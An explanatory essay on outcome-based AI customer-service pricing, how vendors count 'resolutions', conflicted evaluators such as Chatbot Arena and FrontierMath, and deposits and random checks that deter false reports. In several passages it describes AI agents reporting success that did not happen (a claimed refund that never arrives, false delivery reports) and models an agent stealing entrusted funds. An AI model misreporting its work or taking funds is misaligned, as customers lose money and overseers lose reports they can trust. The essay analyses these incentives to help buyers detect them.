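Some vendors of AI customer service agents charge a fixed fee for each conversation in which the agent resolves the problem, and nothing for unsuccessful attempts. Pay-per-token pricing charges for text whether or not it helps anyone. Vendors who charge per resolution are paid when a conversation is marked "resolved," and their own software usually marks it. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a survey in which 23% of companies building AI products charged by outcome, up from 18% six months earlier.

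The arrangement involves a vendor, a buyer such as an online shop, and the buyer's customers. Only the customers know whether they got what they came for, and they have no contract with the vendor.

### What Fin counts as a resolution

Fin is an AI agent from Intercom, which now also calls itself Fin. Salesforce (2026) announced in June that it had agreed to buy the company for about $3.6 billion.

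Intercom charges 99 cents per resolution for Fin, its AI customer service agent. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom's help page on billing, a resolution is confirmed if the customer writes something like "Ok thanks" and assumed if the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. When Fin works inside another company's helpdesk software, a resolution is assumed after 24 hours of silence, according to Fin's pricing page.

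The shop can therefore pay as much for a customer who gives up in annoyance as for a satisfied one, and both pages state this openly. *Pricing por resultado en IA* (Velasco, 2026) compares a vendor in this position to a referee on the payroll.

Intercom does not charge the buyer if Fin only returned a greeting, if the customer ignored a clarifying question, or if Fin detected frustration and passed the conversation to a person. Intercom also cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. However, the charge stands if the customer phones the shop instead.

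Some charges don't depend on a solution. Intercom also charges 99 cents when Fin follows a procedure that the buyer has set up to end with a hand-over to an employee. Its help page is inconsistent about customers who ask for a person. One passage rules out a charge if the customer asks at any point, but another allows a charge if Fin then asks for details, which is an optional setting, and the customer stops replying.

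### Zendesk's second check

Under the May 2026 rules of Zendesk, which sells customer service software, if a customer has not followed up within 72 hours, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. If so, the conversation becomes a "verified resolution" and the buyer pays. If not, it becomes a "contained resolution", which is free. *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service* (Tutova, 2026) gives the price as $1.50 for resolutions bought in advance and $2 otherwise.

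This rule is stricter than Fin's. It is also stricter than Zendesk's earlier rule, under which the model confirmed that the reply was "relevant", because a relevant reply can still be wrong.

In a press release, Zendesk (2026) describes every resolution it charges for as "independently confirmed" by a dedicated AI model. But Zendesk supplies that model and earns money when a conversation passes, so the check is not independent. The model also evaluates only the text of the conversation. If the agent writes that it has issued a refund and the customer leaves satisfied, the text is the same whether or not the money arrives. The older AI judges in Advani's tests were poor at detecting such false successes, though Zendesk's may do better.

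Other vendors use simpler rules. Atlassian counts each closed interaction that its agent resolved without passing it to a person. HubSpot charges 50 cents per resolved conversation. According to OnTheFuze, a third-party guide, a conversation counts as resolved only if the HubSpot agent has at least shared a source or completed an action.

### The bill for 1,000 conversations

Suppose an online shop's agent handles 1,000 conversations in a month. The numbers are invented:

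| What happened | Conversations | Did the agent solve the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer wrote that the answer helped | 250 | Yes |
| Customer got an answer and left satisfied without a word | 300 | Yes |
| Customer got an answer, left and gave up | 120 | No |
| Customer left, then reopened the same chat four days later | 50 | No |
| Customer left, then phoned the shop four days later | 80 | No |
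| Customer asked for a person and got one | 150 | No |
| Customer left before getting an answer | 50 | No |

The agent solved 550 problems. At 99 cents per resolution, the bill depends on the definition:

| What counts as a resolution | Charged | Bill | Unsolved problems among those charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer confirms it | 250 | $247.50 | 0 |
| 72 hours of silence, then a language model approves | 645 | $638.55 | 125 |
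| Silence after an answer, unless the same chat reopens | 750 | $742.50 | 200 |
| Any closed chat that no person took over | 850 | $841.50 | 300 |

The second row resembles Zendesk's rule, and the third resembles Fin's. In the second row, the model approves all 250 confirmed successes, 270 of the 300 silent successes and half of the 250 failures in which the customer had received an answer. These approval figures are hypothetical and not based on Zendesk's real accuracy.

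The shop pays 3.4 times as much under the loosest definition as under the strictest for the same work. The strictest may be unfair to the vendor, which earns nothing for the 300 customers it helped who never wrote back. The vendor would have to charge $2.18 per confirmation to earn as much as it would from all 550 solved problems at 99 cents each, and it might start pestering customers to confirm.

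Buyers also have to consider the price together with the definition of a resolution. At Zendesk's advance price of $1.50 each, the 645 resolutions in the second row would cost $967.50, which is more than the resolutions counted under the loosest definition would cost at 99 cents each.

The definition also affects the performance figures. Until May 2026, Zendesk's automated resolution rate was the share of conversations that ended in a verified resolution. According to Zendesk (2026), the rate now includes contained resolutions too. In the example, that raises it from 64.5% to 80%, although the agent still solves 55% of the problems. Zendesk told buyers to expect an increase, recalculated up to two years of old figures and still charges only for verified resolutions. But a manager who compares the new dashboard with a report saved in April would see an improvement that came only from the new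 definition.

### Silence and the telephone answer signal

Intercom publishes its definition of "resolved" and the buyer accepts it, so charging for a conversation in which the customer goes silent is not fraud. A carrier that signals "answered" for an unanswered call, by contrast, misreports an event that every company on the route understands the same way. Intercom's report becomes false only when somebody reads "resolved" in its ordinary sense, which is an easy mistake to make. For example, *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, a case study by Intercom's billing provider, Stripe, describes Fin as charging only when a customer confirms that the answer worked.

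Switzernet, the Swiss telephone company, treated short calls as a sign that a supplier was failing, whereas under Fin's rule a customer who reads a useless answer and leaves at once counts as a success.

In both cases the seller counts the resolutions it bills for. The shop's employees also have little reason to contact the 120 customers who gave up once the agent's software has marked those chats as resolved. The shop pays $118.80 for the chats under Fin's rule, but losing even a few of those customers could easily cost it more.

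### Who pays when the agent fails

The case for outcome pricing is that the vendor bears the cost of failed attempts. At a flat 50 cents per conversation, the shop would pay $500 whether the agent solved 550 problems or 50. With a fee per resolution, the vendor earns less from a poor agent, so it has a reason to improve the agent. It can also lose money. Rike and Buchanan report that Intercom priced Fin at 99 cents per resolution when it expected each one to cost $1.21, and at first made a loss on each.

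This argument is weaker where the vendor can earn the fee without solving the problem. The vendor usually earns nothing when a customer reaches an employee, but it may earn 99 cents when a customer gives up. If it made human help harder to find, and 30 of the 150 customers who wanted a person gave up instead, it could collect another $29.70.

The shop might not object, because an employee's time can cost more than 99 cents per conversation. The customers would be worse off, and so would the shop if they stopped buying. In a Zendesk survey, 84% of consumers wanted human help to be available at all times.

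The vendors' terms do not show that either company obstructs customers in this way. By default, Fin transfers customers to a person at no charge if they ask for one or show frustration, and buyers can add their own rules. But those rules protect customers only if the buyer wants customers to reach a person.

Zendesk is trying a different arrangement in its Unlimited plan, which is in early access. Tutova reports that the plan charges from 99 cents for each issue resolved in a conversation, "whether by AI, a human, or both". Zendesk therefore loses nothing when an employee takes over, which should weaken its reason to avoid hand-overs. However, the shop also pays Zendesk for problems that its own staff solved.

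### Disputing a charge

Buyers can at least see what they paid for. Intercom lets them open the conversations it charged for. Zendesk provides records for each ticket, including the category it assigned and the reason.

Getting money back is harder. Zendesk's customer agreement (2025) requires a buyer to dispute an invoice in good faith before payment is due, or within 30 days of the invoice if the buyer pays immediately. The clause does not specify what evidence is enough. Intercom's *Terms of Service* (2025) make fees non-refundable, with limited exceptions, and require arbitration for disputes. Their payment section has no procedure for contesting an invoice. A shop that proved a customer had left in frustration might still have no claim, because Fin's definition of a resolved conversation covers that case.

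It is unclear how often counted resolutions match what customers themselves report. Intercom's terms forbid buyers to "publicly disseminate information regarding the performance of the Services", so a buyer that checked its own charges could not freely publish the results.

Some buyers have complained. In the forum thread *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, a Zendesk customer wrote in May 2024 that a bot it had not changed was showing about 1,300 automated resolutions in 30 days, "a lot of them" false. The buyer's allowance was 210 a month, and it expected to pay over $10,000 more a year. It wanted a resolution to count only if the person using the bot clicked to confirm. Unhappy buyers are more likely to post, so such complaints may not be representative, and this one predates Zendesk's current rules.

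### Checks that buyers can run themselves

A shop can count how many customers contact it again about the same order within, say, 14 days. The count has to include phone calls, emails and new chats, which the vendor may not see. In the example, the shop would find the 130 customers who came back, including the 80 who phoned.

Repeat contact can also explain part of a rise in demand. *Zendesk moves beyond ticket closures with outcome-based AI* (Caruana, 2026) reports Zendesk data showing that total interactions roughly doubled among teams with a median automation rate of 41%. Zendesk attributes this to good service attracting requests that companies could not previously afford to handle. But interactions would also double if every customer had to ask twice. A shop can tell new demand from repeat contact by counting separate customers and problems as well as conversations.

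Some customers will come back after any service, so the shop needs a comparison. It could send a random tenth of new conversations straight to employees and compare the share of customers who come back in each group. Without random selection, an agent that keeps the easy questions and passes on the hard ones would look better than the employees.

This still misses the 120 customers who gave up, whom the shop can find only by asking. In the example, 200 of the 750 conversations charged under Fin's rule (27%) left the problem unsolved. If the shop phoned customers from 100 of those 750 conversations, chosen at random, and all of them answered, its estimate would usually be within nine percentage points of 27%.

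Customers who don't answer can make the estimate unreliable. Suppose only 40 of the 100 respond, and 11 say their problem remains. That is 28% of the replies, but the share among all 100 could be anywhere from 11% to 71%. Calling the other 60 again would help more than adding new names. The shop should also start calling as soon as the invoice arrives, or the deadline for disputes may pass before it has the results.

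For many requests, the shop's own records are a better check than anyone's memory. The shop can confirm with its payment provider that a refund went out, with its warehouse that a replacement shipped, and in its website logs that a customer logged in after a password reset. It should also check that the action was right, because an agent that grants a refund against the shop's policy can still get a grateful reply and earn its vendor 99 cents.

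Zendesk's reviewing model needs a different test. The shop can have people pose as customers, ask for something the agent cannot do, and leave without complaint after it answers. If Zendesk bills 20 of 100 such conversations as verified resolutions, its model has approved a fifth of these known failures.

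## Evaluators and auditors paid by those they examine

A shop that has no time to test its customer service agent can rely on someone else's assessment, such as a benchmark score, a ranking or a security certificate. The company that issues the assessment is also an intermediary, because it examines another company's work and provides a success signal to people who can't examine it themselves. The company being examined often chooses and pays the examiner.

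Suppose the operator of the clinic's messaging agent advertises an evaluator's finding that the agent delivers 98% of its texts. The figure could mislead the clinic in several ways:

| Problem | What happened | Would repeating the test expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified result | The evaluator sent no texts, or changed the numbers | Yes |
| Selective testing or publication | The operator entered ten versions of the agent and published only the best score | Partly, because the score would probably drop a little |
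| Weak test, accurately reported | The test counted a text as delivered once the text-message service accepted it | No, the repeat would also show 98% |

Only falsification requires the evaluator to lie. A score can be selective because the evaluator's rules let developers choose which results to publish, and a weak test can be an honest mistake. Someone has to see the unpublished results to spot selection, or examine the test itself to find out that it is weak.

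### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects examiners comes from audits of factories' air and water pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a firm that the plant hired and paid. An auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about $480 per audit on average, and the researchers estimated that taking and analysing the samples cost roughly $800 at a textile plant, the most common kind. They inferred that auditors often skipped some measurements.

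The experiment covered 473 plants. For a random half, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

1. They drew an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

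Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know that this could happen. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what the colleges measured:

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
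| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The gap between the auditors' and the colleges' compliance rates shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. The dust readings suggest how auditors worked under the old system. They probably invented numbers just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), which would pass without attracting attention. The colleges found more very clean plants than the auditors did, and also more dirty ones.

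Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed system. The difference between the systems was therefore not simply a result of better auditors moving to the reformed one.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few plants with extreme readings also influenced the average. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

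### Why the parts of the reform are hard to separate

Every plant in the reformed group got the whole package of changes, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Duflo and colleagues judged the sample too small to test the changes separately, and they doubted that some would work alone.

A higher fee without re-checks would probably have changed little. The researchers estimated that doing the work properly added about $520 to an auditor's costs, while the average fee rose by only $420. An auditor who kept inventing numbers could have kept the extra money. With re-checks but no assignment, plants could still have hired a firm known for leniency. If the researchers had assigned auditors without setting a fee that covered the work, audit firms would have kept skipping measurements.

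Two findings offer partial clues. Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when pay for accuracy began in the second. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but it began everywhere at the same time, so another change that January could have contributed. There is also tentative evidence that audit firms reported more accurately at old-system plants after a recent re-check of one of their clients, perhaps because they realised that the colleges might re-check those plants too.

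Honest auditors also cannot report on plants that nobody asks them to visit. In each year of the experiment, about 30% of the plants submitted no audit, although the law required one and the regulator could enforce this by cutting off water and electricity. The results suggest that under the old system, especially dirty plants tended not to submit audits. AI developers can similarly choose which test results the public sees.

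### Private tests at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and picks the better one. The operator, LMArena (now called Arena), turns these votes into scores that predict which of two models would win a vote. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 50 points should beat it about 57% of the time, and one that leads by 100 points about 64%.

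*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on two million contests and found that developers could enter several unreleased versions of a model under disguised names, then publish a score only for the version they released. It counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4.

A developer that picks the best of several scores will tend to get one that is too high, even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured score *s* is the model's true score plus a chance error, and the highest score usually has a lucky error. On average over many repetitions (written E),

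E[max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ)] > E[*s*₁] for *n* ≥ 2.

If the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of two identical versions will score about 6 points too high, the best of ten about 15, and the best of 27 about 20.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. They entered the same small model twice without telling LMArena that the two were identical. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

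LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. It correctly points out that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so their scores are consistent with each other. But Singh and colleagues' argument holds even if the whole gap is noise, because a developer that publishes only the higher score benefits from the noise.

LMArena's objection to the simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* is stronger. The simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed versions vary, and the paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and expects even that to disappear as new votes arrive. In the example above, if the 20 points due to luck came from 2,000 votes, they would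 shrink to 10 after 2,000 new votes and to 4 after 8,000. However, developers usually announce their rankings at launch, when luck affects the score most.

Only part of the gain from private testing is luck, since versions differ and the votes help a developer find the one people prefer. LMArena considers this a benefit, but it helps buyers only if the developer sells the version it tested, which Singh and colleagues say the leaderboard does not guarantee. Buyers also need the voters' tastes to resemble their own. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-style prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that this test uses only 500 questions and an AI judge instead of human voters.

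The two sides also disagree about who could test privately. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. LMArena replies that it published its policy in March 2024, that any developer can submit as many versions as capacity allows, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for the AI company Cohere since January 2025. Both accounts could be true, since some developers may not have known about an option that was open to all. The critics also have a stake, because several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

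As a remedy, Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time. LMArena promised only to say explicitly that all developers may test several versions, and to mark a score as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in if more than ten versions had been tested in parallel. It also defended publishing results only for publicly available models, which leaves readers unable to see how many versions a developer tried before getting a score.

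The dispute is about how developers select which models to publish, and nobody in it accuses LMArena of inventing votes. Repeating the published model's contests would not show how many other models the developer had discarded.

### A leaderboard with paying customers

The conflict of interest grew after that dispute. In September 2025, LMArena began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), the service reached $100 million in annualized revenue within eight months. Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* lists OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among its customers. Companies whose models appear in the ranking therefore now pay the company that runs it.

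When it announced the service, LMArena promised to evaluate all publicly released models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". It also has less room to please a customer than a Gujarat auditor had, because its verdicts come from public votes. But it still decides how often each model appears, when to retire one and which results to publish.

Singh and colleagues found that, before the paid service existed, developers differed widely in how often their models took part in contests. On their busiest days, models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, while the highest figure for the smaller developer Reka was 3.3%. More contests give a developer more prompts to learn from. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users. This reason is plausible, and the large developers have many of the best models.

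There is no evidence that a customer has bought a better rank. But customers pay for what they use and have not committed to recurring payments, so a developer that disliked its treatment could quickly withdraw its business, as plants in Gujarat could from their auditors.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of them. Other models had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). Around the same time, the public learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

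According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except for a planned holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who had paid. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch could have told the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and it admits that many of them did not know.

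In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said in a comment quoted by The Decoder that Epoch couldn't "vouch for it" until it had run its own test on the holdout set. Nothing in these accounts shows that OpenAI trained on the solutions or misreported the score.

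The 50-problem holdout set could reveal a large gap in a model's scores but not a small one. If a model solved 25% of the other 250 problems but only 10% of the holdout set, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If it solved 20% of the holdout set, chance could easily explain the gap.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that Epoch took no part in OpenAI's own tests of o3. It lists several innocent reasons why OpenAI's results might differ from Epoch's, such as more computing time or a different selection of problems. The same page reports that xAI paid Epoch to evaluate its Grok 4 model and supplied computing credits. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish any result. It then gave Grok 4 a score of 2% on the 48 private problems of the hardest tier, and noted that technical errors had affected eight of them. Epoch thus published a poor score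 for a paying customer, but one case is weak evidence of how it would treat a larger and more regular customer.

The benchmark's most serious known fault, errors in its problems, had no obvious connection with its funding. Epoch AI had estimated from second reviews of a sample that about one problem in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced a revision that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

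The test was weak, but its results were reported accurately. The published scores gave the share of answers that matched Epoch's answer key, so a correct answer counted as a mistake wherever the key was wrong. If a third of the key's answers were wrong, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would score only about 67%. Running the test again with the same key would have reproduced the error.

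Secrecy probably helped the errors survive. Epoch has published only twelve problems because developers could train on the rest if they were public. Outsiders can't correct problems they have never seen. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls any organisation that hides some or all of its testing process a "private evaluator", and discusses Chatbot Arena as an example. A few outside mathematicians could review the problems under a confidentiality agreement, but FrontierMath's terms require Epoch to get OpenAI's written permission before sharing them with anyone.

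### Allegations of pre-written audits at Delve

The most serious recent accusation of certifying work that nobody had done concerns Delve, a start-up that sells software for passing security audits. Its valuation quickly reached $300 million, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026). Many of Delve's clients wanted a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm states that it has examined a company's security controls. Clients show this report to their own customers, who rarely see the controls themselves.

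*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), published in March 2026 by an anonymous former client, alleges that the company supplied fabricated evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions before any auditor had reviewed the evidence. The audit firms then allegedly signed without checking. Corporate Compliance Insights reports the claim that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, down to their grammatical errors.

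Delve denies this. It says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the supposed evidence consisted of standard templates, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Infinity Compliance quotes Delve as saying, "We have never signed an audit report". DeepDelver also alleges that nearly all of Delve's recent clients used just two audit firms. One of them, Accorp, has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the consultancy Development Corporate.

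In April, Delve said it would drop audit firms that fell below its standards and offer clients free repeat audits. According to UDLAP Observatorio Global's summary of a TechCrunch article, one of Delve's founders admitted the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, which is an admission of poor quality but not of fabrication.

The near-identical reports are consistent with fraud, but they don't prove it. Shared templates would explain why many companies describe their controls in the same words, but not why auditors reached identically worded findings before seeing the evidence, if that is what happened. The dates of the drafts and the auditors' working papers should show whether anybody examined each company.

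DeepDelver admits that their own company, a client of Delve, adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. The company also won business with the help of a web page listing security measures, more than half of which, DeepDelver says, it had not put in place. If this is true, the company had its own reasons to accept a false report, and the people most exposed were its customers, who had no contract with Delve or the auditor.

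Even on Delve's version of events, the audit firms had an incentive to pass its clients. Delve kept a network of these firms and sold speed, so a firm that failed many clients would have been a less attractive partner. DeepDelver says that Delve reassured clients that it had never failed an audit. That record could reflect either compliant clients or unreliable audits, just as a telephone supplier's 100% completion rate could reflect either good service or false reports.

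A customer who receives a SOC 2 report can ask the audit firm, using contact details that the supplier did not provide, whether it issued the report and which tests it ran. The customer can also pick one control at random and ask those said to have performed it, such as outside security testers, to confirm that they did.

### Who chooses, who pays and who re-checks

The Gujarat reform changed who chose the auditor, who paid and who re-checked the work. Chatbot Arena and FrontierMath have quite different arrangements:

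| | Reformed audits in Gujarat | Chatbot Arena | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to test | Regulator names the plants, and a random draw picks the auditor | Developers submit unreleased versions | Epoch can test any model |
| Who pays | A central fund | Investors, and companies that buy evaluations | OpenAI for the problems, xAI for one evaluation |
| What the examined party knows | The date of the audit, but not of a re-check | Every prompt, if its model runs on its own servers | OpenAI has most of the solutions |
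| Who re-checks | Engineering colleges | Outside researchers with partial data | Mainly Epoch itself |

Random assignment would be easiest to adopt for security certificates. Many accounting firms can produce a SOC 2 report, so a professional body could pick one at random for each client, and a company like Delve could no longer influence the choice. Random assignment requires several qualified examiners, though. Gujarat had 34 audit firms in the second year, whereas The Next Web reports that the only other start-up with a crowdsourced ranking of AI models closed in March 2026. The examined company also has to accept the examiner it is assigned. Gujarat's plants were legally required to submit an audit, but a developer that dislikes a leaderboard's rules can withhold its unreleased models.

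Replacing the auditor every few years is a milder proposal. Three former heads of the US financial regulator argued for it in company accounting, but Congress did not adopt it. Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit and still produced false readings, since a plant that has to change auditors can pick another lenient one. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year when an examiner needs a long time to understand a client. This probably applies to anyone who examines an AI developer's internal safety procedures.

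Paying examiners from a common fund keeps their verdicts from affecting whether they get more work. Duflo and colleagues cite research that compared two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A flat fee paid in advance, which xAI may have given Epoch, protects the current verdict but leaves the evaluator hoping for repeat business. Several developers could contribute to a fund for benchmarks without any of them owning the problems, but someone would have to make them pay. Duflo and colleagues raised the money for their own experiment themselves.

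When a model answers test questions on its developer's own servers, the developer can keep the questions and train the next model on them. Pollution auditors did not have this problem. Singh and colleagues note that developers with their own servers receive all the Arena prompts sent to their models, while those whose models run on another company's servers can request only 20% of the data. Evaluators could keep their questions from the developer by running the model on computers the developer does not control, if the developer agrees to hand over the weights.

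Plants in both groups knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters harder that day, so the unannounced re-checks were important. An evaluator can similarly test the public service through an ordinary customer account some weeks after the official evaluation. It would also need one of the statistical tests described earlier to confirm it was getting the same model.

Re-checks should in some ways be easier for AI than for pollution, because a stored version of a model stays the same while a plant's emissions change from day to day. Agreeing on the test conditions is harder. In Gujarat, auditors and colleges used the same standard procedures and technology, but evaluators of AI models choose how much computing to allow and which tools to supply. Epoch once raised its limit on the length of models' work tenfold. Two honest evaluators can therefore report different scores, so a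 re-check is informative only if both publish their settings and keep complete records.

Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical design in which the principal secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. They thought re-checks were a good substitute because pollution varies anyway. For AI, secret changes may be more practical. A regulator could give an evaluator a model with a known fault or, as Singh and colleagues did at Chatbot Arena, the same model under two names. A hidden test of a security auditor could use a volunteer company that has switched off one required control.

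Paying auditors for accuracy requires a trustworthy second check. A second auditor can establish whether a company's laptops are encrypted, but it is much harder to determine which of two evaluators was right about whether a model is safe. A bonus for agreeing with the re-checker could lead both to give the conventional answer. Re-checkers can also become too friendly with the auditors, which Duflo and colleagues saw as a risk if the reform lasted longer than two years.

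The researchers put the cost of the Gujarat reform at around $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive. Most of that benefit depended on a regulator willing to act. It ordered or threatened closure in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where a plant exceeded it by less than half, and only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. A more honest AI evaluation would probably also change little if the developer didn't risk losing customers or permission to sell.

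## Deposits, random checks and payment for verified results

A company that hires an AI agent has milder sanctions than the regulator in Gujarat, which could close a plant that broke the limits. The company can refuse to pay, stop buying from the agent's operator, or keep a deposit, which is money a contractor puts up in advance and loses if someone shows its report to be false. Simple arithmetic shows when these losses are large enough to make honest reporting more profitable than false reporting.

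### The condition for honest reporting

Suppose a contractor can save an amount *c* by skipping a job and reporting it as done. The buyer catches such a report with probability *p*, and the contractor then loses its fee *w*, future business worth *V* and its deposit *D*. On average it earns

honest work: *w* + *V* − *c*

false report: (1 − *p*)(*w* + *V*) − *pD*

Honest work pays at least as well when

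*p*(*w* + *V* + *D*) ≥ *c*.

Suppose a contractor is paid $10 for a job that costs $8 to do, has put down a $30 deposit, and expects no further business from the buyer. A contractor caught filing a false report loses the payment and the deposit, $40 in total, so the buyer must catch at least 8/40, or 20%, of false reports to keep them from being profitable. Without the deposit, the buyer would have to catch 80%. If a check detects only half of the false reports it examines, the buyer has to check 40% of jobs to catch 20% of false reports.

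Checks also make mistakes. If the buyer wrongly fails honest work with probability *f*, an honest contractor sometimes loses the same $40, and the condition becomes

(*p* − *f*)(*w* + *V* + *D*) ≥ *c*.

With *f* at 5%, the buyer must catch 25% of false reports.

The same reasoning applies to neglect. In an earlier example, the operator of a messaging agent charged $10 a job and earned $3 more per job by not checking the agent's reports, a tenth of which were false. If customers caught every false report, and the operator lost the fee and a deposit each time, a $20 deposit would make checking worthwhile. If customers caught only half, the deposit would have to be $50.

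The contract determines how much of the fee is at risk. The text-message supplier described earlier saved $900 by dropping 3% of a shop's million texts. If the shop can withhold only the $1,200 it owes for the missing texts, it has to catch the supplier 75% of the time to make the cheating unprofitable, which takes about 46 test phones. If it can withhold the whole $40,000, one test phone is enough, because a 3% chance of losing $40,000 outweighs the $900 saved. But that contract could also ruin an honest supplier whose software produced one wrong receipt.

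### Sellers with little to lose

A contractor that makes $2 a job and expects twenty more jobs from the same buyer could lose $40 in future profit if it is caught making a false report. Even without a deposit, the buyer needs to catch only 16% of false reports to deter them. If competition cuts the price to $8.20, the twenty jobs are worth only $4 in profit, and the buyer must catch 66%. An anonymous seller that can return under another name has almost no future business to lose at any price. By contrast, an intermediary removed from the FCC's register of carriers loses all its American business.

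A large penalty in a contract may not help either. If the penalty is $100 but the contractor's company owns only $5, the company can lose at most that $5 and its fee. A deposit avoids this problem because someone else already holds the money, but it has to grow with the amount of work. A contractor that skips 100 jobs at once saves $800. If a single $30 deposit covers all the jobs and the buyer catches 20 of them, the contractor loses only $230, which is the deposit plus the fees for those 20 jobs.

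A good reputation can make cheating more attractive. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent that can take the money customers have entrusted to it and start again under a new identity. In one setting, the agent earns a 6% fee, could steal 70% of the money it handles, and values a dollar in the next period at 90 cents today. If it handles $1,000 per period, its fees from staying honest are worth $60 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = $600, while theft brings $700. If a better reputation doubles its business, the gain from theft over honesty also doubles, from $100 to $200.

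A deposit of 20% of the money handled reverses this. Theft now brings $500 after the loss of the deposit. If tying up the $200 costs the agent 3% per period, its fees are still worth $540. (These sums leave out the cost of good service and what the agent could earn after starting again.)

Gatta and colleagues also prove that, for agents that stay honest, a larger deposit never increases effort and may reduce it, because tying up money makes extra business less profitable. They therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating. Their model assumes that misconduct always damages the agent's position, which fits stolen funds better than a text that silently fails to arrive. They have not tested the model on a real market.

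### How wrongful failures limit the deposit

It might seem that a buyer could demand a huge deposit and hardly ever check. But an honest contractor can lose its deposit too. The table returns to the $10 job, on which an honest contractor makes $2, and assumes that the buyer wrongly fails 1% of good work:

| Deposit | Share of false reports the buyer must catch | Honest contractor's average loss per job | Profit left |
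|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 81% | $0.10 | $1.90 |
| $30 | 21% | $0.40 | $1.60 |
| $70 | 11% | $0.80 | $1.20 |
| $190 | 5% | $2.00 | $0 |

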